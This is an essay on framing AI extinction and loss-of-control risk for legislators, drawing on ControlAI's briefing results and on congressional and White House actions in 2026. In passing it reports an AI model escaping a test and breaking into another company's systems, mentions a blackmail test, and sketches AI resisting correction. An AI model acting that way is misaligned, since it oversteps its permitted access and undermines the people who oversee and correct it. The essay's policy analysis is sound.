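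Another danger is that the government treats AI as a security matter and then gives control of it to too few people. In *Locked Down*, Leicht fears that blind trust in this process will put the most advanced AI under the intelligence community or capricious political appointees, who could then entrench their own power. Leicht still supports taking real security risks seriously, but wants to divide authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, the president and Congress, and the government and outside groups. An advocate can ask for this division, for example by proposing that a civilian agency run the tests and report the results to Congress.

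Others want to use the security frame for diplomacy. At the launch event that Mauro describes, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called for detailed talks with China on weapons, cyberattacks and the use of AI in nuclear systems. He also wanted policymakers to consider what the executive branch can do under its existing powers, since Congress is slow. The frame also appeals to both parties. Ball (2026) wrote *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* with a co-author from the other party, and both had guided AI policy for presidents.

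### Lost jobs

The discussion of the term "warning shot" also led Kasten to a framing that has little to do with security. A reader suggested that mass unemployment would probably be enough to move politicians. The reader thought that most people are unsure whether AI will become more capable than humans, but would readily believe that such an AI could be dangerous.

Kasten replied that others had recently told him the same, and that he found the argument more persuasive than he used to. He wrote that asking whether AI will take all the jobs is another way of asking "will I suddenly lose the ability to feed and protect those I love." He called it an apocalypse in microcosm that people can understand with little theory. A universal basic income might reduce the harm, but he doubted that the average person expects to get one.

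Starting with job losses probably works better on members of Congress, who have to win elections, than on intelligence analysts. But a legislator who fears unemployment may propose retraining or a tax on automation, and neither would keep a superintelligence under control. AI could put millions of people out of work while doing exactly what its owners want, so an advocate who starts with jobs still has to explain why a system able to replace nearly everyone might also be hard to stop.

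### One warning in two versions

The two passages below are the author's illustration, and neither comes from Kasten. Both warn about loss of control. The first is in abstract terms:

> Advanced AI systems may acquire goals that their developers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so such a system would have reason to resist correction. If it were far more capable than people, it could cause human extinction. Governments should prohibit superintelligence until researchers know how to control it.

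The second is for a national-security official:

> In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. A more capable model could break into a power grid's systems, and its developer might be unable to shut it down. The result could be a mass casualty event with no foreign government to deter or negotiate with. Building such a model before China does would not protect us from it. Congress should require companies to report containment failures within three days and authorize one civilian agency to test the most capable models, using classified intelligence where necessary.

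The second version begins with an event that an official can check. It names a target that the government already protects and makes requests small enough for a staffer to put in a memo. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a real briefing book, starts in a similar way. It acknowledges AI's benefits to the economy and the military, then explains how AI worsens dangers policymakers already know, such as cyberattacks and the spread of nuclear and biological weapons.

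But the security version leaves out extinction. A reader may picture a terrible attack from which the country recovers, and conclude that better network security is enough. The security version also omits why a system might resist its developers, so a skeptic can dismiss the July incident as a bug that OpenAI will fix. One LessWrong writer similarly suggested that if an AI-assisted hack or a sudden military advance is what finally gets Washington's attention, it may be harder to argue for measures against misalignment.

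The request has also shrunk, from a ban to a reporting rule and a testing agency. An advocate who wants the ban should say so, perhaps after the official has agreed that the smaller steps make sense. If the official asks for a shorter version, the sentence about China should stay, because without it the passage could be read as an argument for building AI faster.

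## What briefing campaigns and lawmakers' own statements show

Several advocates have given lawmakers and staffers warnings like these and reported the results. None set out to test Kasten's advice, but their reports describe how they got meetings and which wording lawmakers were willing to endorse publicly. Lawmakers' own speeches and bills are a useful check on these reports, since a politician who was only being polite to a visitor is unlikely to repeat the warning in public.

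### Meetings with congressional staff

Although dated, Orpheus's 50 to 70 meetings in 2023 come closest to what Kasten recommends, since they began with cold emails. Orpheus and hath recount that many staffers readily accepted that AI could threaten global security, though Orpheus had expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Some staffers were already worried about something like Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

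Few of them planned to do anything about it. Orpheus counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. Others were just glad somebody else was thinking about the problem. So disbelief doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, at least among people willing to meet.

Readers objected that the account overlooked committees and that staffers are skilled at seeming to listen. Orpheus had given a similar warning about staffers. Staffers did introduce Orpheus to two members of Congress, which is weak evidence of real interest because politeness didn't require it.

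Orpheus usually mentioned loss of control and superintelligence only as part of a longer list of dangers, and later regretted not emphasizing them more. The later review of the dialogue also says it is no longer as useful to stress that AI matters for national security, because that is now well established. An advocate who does so could easily spend half an hour persuading an official of something the official already believes. Orpheus suggests explaining specific dangers, especially misalignment, and bringing draft legislation or a memo with a request for a particular agency.

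The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group whose director at the time wrote on LessWrong as Mass_Driver, held regular meetings with congressional offices and organized panels. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, quotes some of the resulting notes. In December 2024, staff in at least five offices were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Two months later, a representative didn't know that people can't simply read a large language model to see how it works. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data center is.

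Mass_Driver chose these stories to argue that the field needs more advocates, so they may not be typical. Offices have probably learned a lot since the cyber incidents of 2026. But someone who doesn't know what a data center is needs an explanation before it matters much whether AI risk is framed as extinction or national security.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI has published much more data, but its results so far come mostly from Britain. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with UK parliamentarians, has written two accounts of that work. The first, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers late 2024 to mid-May 2025. One in three of the lawmakers agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly.

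The second account runs to February 2026 and covers 140 introductory briefings. Of these, 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. None were with members of Congress. Alon Torres offers advocates a cheat sheet with lessons from "140+ congressional briefings", but that figure probably comes from these British meetings.

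ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to support a short statement. Its supporters state that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The supporters also praise specialized AI for science and medicine, warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

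García Martínez recalls that when ControlAI first showed this text to some staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it. The total reached 125 by May 5, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by lgonza and a colleague.

The success rate also rose. lgonza puts it at 48.5%, counting only politicians who didn't support the campaign before their meeting. The pitch may have improved, but García Martínez also says that once 40 or 50 people had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join when people they trusted already had. Some politicians signed without a meeting. If the 48.5% applies to all of the 160 or so meetings, about 78 of the 125 signatures came from a meeting and the rest did not.

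lgonza also compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. ControlAI collected its 125 names in 16 months with about three people working on Parliament. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took five and a half years to get 246. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, but it had a wealthy chairman and early support from Boris Johnson. Both writers of the comparison belong to a group that works with ControlAI, as they disclose, and ControlAI commented on their draft. Even if the figures are right, they show how fast the campaign grew and not whether it would have grown faster without the word "extinction".

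### What the signatures say about the word "extinction"

The result shows that the prediction that nobody would sign was wrong. García Martínez now asks how many people a piece of feedback comes from, and wants much more evidence before changing a message that matters to her. Advocates in Washington could do the same when one or two insiders tell them a word is unusable.

It's much weaker evidence that extinction is the best way to present the risk. Everyone saw the same statement, which mentions both extinction and national security, so nobody can tell which part persuaded them. ControlAI itself describes the signatures both ways. García Martínez writes that the supporters acknowledged the concern that AI could cause extinction, while *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (Andrea, 2026) describes them as recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat.

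How ControlAI introduced the word probably mattered too. García Martínez advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and a policy adviser has little authority to answer. Instead, she quotes the experts' 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories. Some parliamentarians remark that even Bill Gates is on it. She then explains why the people building AI are worried. So the British result is better evidence for quoting experts on extinction than for making the claim yourself.

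The request was also fairly mild, since the government had already promised binding regulation. When the campaign turned to legislation, it used more security language. In March 2026, MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency". lgonza reports that the definition covers large-scale disruption of infrastructure, serious damage to national security and severe harm to human life. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment. Warnings about extinction helped recruit supporters, and security terms gave them something to write into law, so advocates may be able to use both.

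None of these campaigns can show which framing works better, because none sent randomly chosen offices requests that were identical except for the framing. Broockman ran that kind of test with donors and constituents. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 members of the public, in which headlines about catastrophic AI risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The essay still argues that extinction is the wrong framing for building public pressure, but credits ControlAI with using it successfully on parliamentarians. These claims could both be true, because parliamentarians get 45 minutes with someone who can answer questions, while voters glance at a headline.

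### The same campaign in the United States

ControlAI began briefing members of Congress and their staff in mid-2025. Its British and American efforts differ in more than size:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 16 months, to May 2026 | About nine months, to spring 2026 |
| Full-time staff | About 3 | About 1.2 |
| Contacts | 160+ meetings, mostly with parliamentarians | 18 members of Congress, and staff at 90+ offices |
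| Main request | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | A global ban on developing superintelligence |
| Named supporters | 125 | None listed |

The last row matters most. On its page about its American work, ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings and 195,000 messages from constituents to elected officials, but lists no lawmakers as supporters. This doesn't mean the briefings failed, because the American effort is newer and smaller and asks for much more. But "one in three" and "one in two" aren't reliable estimates of the chance of persuading a member of Congress.

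The figures support Kasten's advice about access. Most of the British meetings came from cold outreach, and García Martínez found that more parliamentarians replied than she expected. She followed up relentlessly, and some thanked her for it. The figures also show how much harder it is to meet a member of Congress in Washington. In Britain, 126 of the 140 introductory briefings were with a parliamentarian, while in the United States ControlAI mostly met staff.

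Taking a public position may also be riskier for an American politician than for a British one. García Martínez notes that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two political groups before the 2026 elections to try to unseat politicians they considered unhelpful to AI. Members of Congress also have to answer the question staffers asked Orpheus about losing to China. That question is less pressing for British MPs because the UK isn't one of the two countries leading the race.

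### What members of Congress say in public

*What Washington says about AGI* (2026), a study posted on LessWrong in January, tried to cover all of Congress. It used Anthropic's Claude to search the web for each member's statements on AI, then OpenAI's GPT-4o to score the members on how seriously they take AGI, how much they worry about a risk to humanity and how much they focus on competition with China. It then plotted the scores against a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each member is.

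Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the author left them out of the plots. Only about 20 members, from both parties, seemed to take AGI seriously. The scores for concern about humanity looked mostly like noise, but the majority of the most worried members were Democrats. Most members brought up China when they talked about AI, and the most conservative members were more likely to talk only about China.

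The author lists 21 members of Congress who take AGI seriously, of whom eleven are Democrats or independents who caucus with them and ten are Republicans. The author describes six of the Republicans as only or mostly concerned about losing a race to China, but just one of the Democrats, Senator Elissa Slotkin. Convincing a Republican office that AGI is coming could therefore make it more eager to build AGI first.

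The exact scores may be unreliable. The author calls them noisy and only spot-checked them, though the quotations held up well, with one minor mistake. Some of the evidence is also thin. For example, Representative Dan Crenshaw is on the list because of a 2023 podcast with Yudkowsky. A member who has said nothing about AI may still have a view, or may have formed one since January.

The study supports Kasten's view that Washington sees AI largely in terms of China, although he was mainly describing national-security officials. It also shows that "national security" is too broad a label for a framing, because some lawmakers' security concerns are not mainly about winning a race. Republican Senator Mike Rounds worries that criminals could use AI to create pandemics, and Democratic Representative Jill Tokuda has asked whether a loss of control in any country could produce an independent AI that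 the whole world would have to contain.

Some lawmakers combine warnings about losing control of AI with warnings about China. At the June 2025 House hearing where Neal Dunn asked about the blackmail test, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described a "rogue AI army" that had broken free of human control. He immediately added that China is trying to dominate AGI and that this must not happen (U.S. Congress, 2025).

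### Congress in 2026

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable in April at which members raised many different worries, including leaks of government data, fake pornography, the energy AI uses and its role in the war with Iran. One Republican feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. Another, the former Navy SEAL Eli Crane, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, a think-tank founder, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

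After the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, lawmakers had a specific event to ask about. Republican Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and said a subcommittee would investigate. LaCasse quotes him describing models "going rogue" and calling the company's test reckless, so he treated the incident as both loss of control and corporate negligence. Democratic Representative Ted Lieu repeated his call for a kill switch. House Democrats also began planning an AI committee with subpoena power in case they won the chamber in November.

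Rep. Casar's office released a letter asking the Speaker of the House for hearings at which AI executives would testify under oath. The letter began with the incidents and the larger catastrophe that might follow, then warned of unemployment on a scale not seen since the Great Depression. Combining these warnings makes political sense because a colleague who doesn't believe in rogue AI may still worry about jobs.

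On September 16, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for senators from both parties. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported beforehand that it would cover the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed the announced speakers as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Senators could therefore hear a famous scientist's warning along with details of an actual incident.

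Tegmark said afterwards that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He was among those trying to persuade them, so his impression is open to the same doubt as Orpheus's. He also called for an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. García Martínez uses a similar comparison in Britain, pointing out that engineers have to show a bridge or an aircraft is safe before the public uses it. Both comparisons present AI as a product that needs a safety check, which is easy to understand without any theory about superintelligence.

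### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. The bill resembles the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, although the prohibition in that plan would last 20 years.

The sponsors used many framings. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, opens with a warning that "AI oligarchs" are building machines that humans cannot control. It then describes AI systems that hacked other companies and warns of viruses that could kill tens of millions of people. Casar complains that the government regulates AI less than the average food truck. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or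 a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The legal definition also uses security language. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". They compare the maximum sentence of 20 years to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The definition also covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. "Match" seems to include AGI, so the ban may reach further than its name suggests.

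The bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Since the group already accepts the danger, better framing alone probably wouldn't have won its endorsement.

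### The White House

The same week, President Trump described AI as a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, adding that America was far ahead of China and would stay there. Roll Call also reported that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, started from the same rivalry but wanted an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

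On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its stated purpose is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump also said the task force would protect Americans' interests and consult public interest groups, religious organizations and companies that run critical infrastructure.

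A national-security official now leads the government's work on AI, as someone following Kasten's reasoning might have hoped, but his instructions are mainly about staying ahead, which is the standard playbook Orpheus described. Advocates could still use the consultations to ask the task force who would be responsible for stopping a model that escaped its developer.

They should be careful with the word "superintelligence", though. Trump uses it for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. An official who now uses the word the same way could think a request to ban superintelligence meant banning all AI, so it would be safer to ask for a ban on building AI that nobody can control.
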